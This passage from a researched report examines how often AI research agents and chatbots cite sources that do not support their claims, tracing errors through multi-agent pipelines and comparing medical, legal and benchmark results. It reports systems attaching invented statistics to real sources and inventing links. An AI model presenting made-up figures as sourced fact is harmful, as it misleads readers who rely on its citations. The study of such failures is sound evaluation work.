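A source can also be genuine but out of date, like the abortion case that Lexis+ AI cited. Neither a link checker nor a citation accuracy score would detect this.

### Tracing errors within a system

Research agents usually consist of several smaller agents, and a citation can go wrong at any stage. In AI-Q, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator directs the work and assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences back through AI-Q and two other open systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open systems on DeepResearch Bench.

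For each unsupported sentence, a language model checks whether the agent that wrote the sentence had received material supporting it, and whether that agent carried the citations over correctly. If the agent made no mistake, the model checks the agent that supplied the material, and continues back in this way until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

| System | Citation recall | Main source of errors in the final report | Share of errors that were invented content |
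|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator, 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator, 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator, 100% | 95% |

AI-Q's recall is lower here than the 65% above because this test used a different sample of 20 questions.

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were in the citations. The agent had some basis for a sentence in its notes, but it relied on a note with no citation, left the citation out, or cited only some of the sources it needed. MS-Agent sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A low recall score for these systems therefore doesn't show that most of the unsupported sentences were false. TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious because it often attached a precise but invented statistic to a real source. This may be because it runs on a much smaller model than the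 other two systems' orchestrators, but the study didn't test the same system with different models.

The tracing method may overstate the orchestrator's share of the errors. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled each agent's output separately, AI-Q's orchestrator made mistakes in 31% of sentences and its researchers in 71%, though many of the researchers' mistakes may never have reached the final report. The method starts with the final report and stops at the first error it finds, so if a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. Human annotators agreed with the automatic method on 76% of 50 test sentences, so some of its individual verdicts are probably wrong.

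AI-Q's search agents made mistakes in 3.8% of their extracts from single pages and 62% of the sentences in their summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher agents' notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no clear change in the report's quality. In a separate test, telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The recall scores have standard errors of three to four points, so the recall gains of about five points are uncertain.

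### Medical and legal answers

SourceCheckup, a medical study by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), found that when GPT-4o used web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported. Just over half of the actual answers were, which suggests that unsupported statements clustered in some answers, as errors did in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied.

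SourceCheckup also tested whether links worked. Rao and colleagues report that, in that test, models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search avoided invented links. In their own DeepResearch Bench sample, however, 3% to 13% of the links appeared to be invented, even though all ten systems had search tools.

Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it, so the rate combines errors of fact with errors of attribution. Some of the questions contained a false premise or asked about law that had recently changed, so the rate for everyday questions could be different.

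Later results in law depend heavily on the test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 55.3% for that model on Legal Research Bench in September 2026, while an older Perplexity system had scored 90.2% on DRACO's law tasks. Because the tasks and scoring differ, the two results don't show that systems got worse at legal research, and neither can be compared directly with the 2024 hallucination rates.

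### Results from newer systems

Most of the citation figures above describe systems from 2025 and early 2026, and overall DRACO scores have risen since then. Steel.dev lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, compared with 70.5% for the best system in the original paper. But the two scores came from different judges, and changing the judge can shift a system's score by more than 20 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another. The best system in the original paper scored 50.4%, 70.5% or 75.5%, depending on the judge.

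Scores from the same judge are easier to compare. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 77.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% and Mythos 5 scored 86.4%. That suggests progress, although Anthropic was testing its own models and used its own model as the judge. The scores also combine facts, analysis, presentation and citations, so they don't show how much the citations improved.

A newer model can also be more accurate than its predecessor and still make more false statements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates factual claims slightly more often. This can happen if a model attempts more questions and abstains less often.

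### Separating length and subject from other differences

Studies of deployed systems show how often citations failed in particular products at a particular time. They can't show whether longer answers or specialist subjects caused the failures, because the products also differ in their models, search tools and instructions.

Rao and colleagues suggest that systems that give more citations may choose them less carefully. In their ExpertQA test, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, and GPT-5.1's share of dead links was twice as high. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only 28 links per question and had a higher share of dead links than GPT-5.1. With only three models, each from a different company, something other than the number of links could easily explain the differences.

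DRACO's results show no clear relationship with length either. Across its seven systems, the correlation between average tokens produced and overall score is about −0.04. OpenAI's o3 agent produced the most tokens and scored 52.1%, while Claude Opus 4.5 produced the fewest and scored 46.7%. Differences between models could hide an effect of length within each one, so this doesn't contradict the experiments in which GPT-4o became less accurate as its answers grew longer.

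Comparing two products from the same company on the same questions removes some of these differences. On the DeepResearch Bench questions, Gemini's research agent invented a larger share of its links than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search did. Subject matter can't explain the gap, since both answered the same questions. But the agent searched in more stages and gave about seven times as many links, so the gap could be due to the length of its reports, the way it searched or something else.
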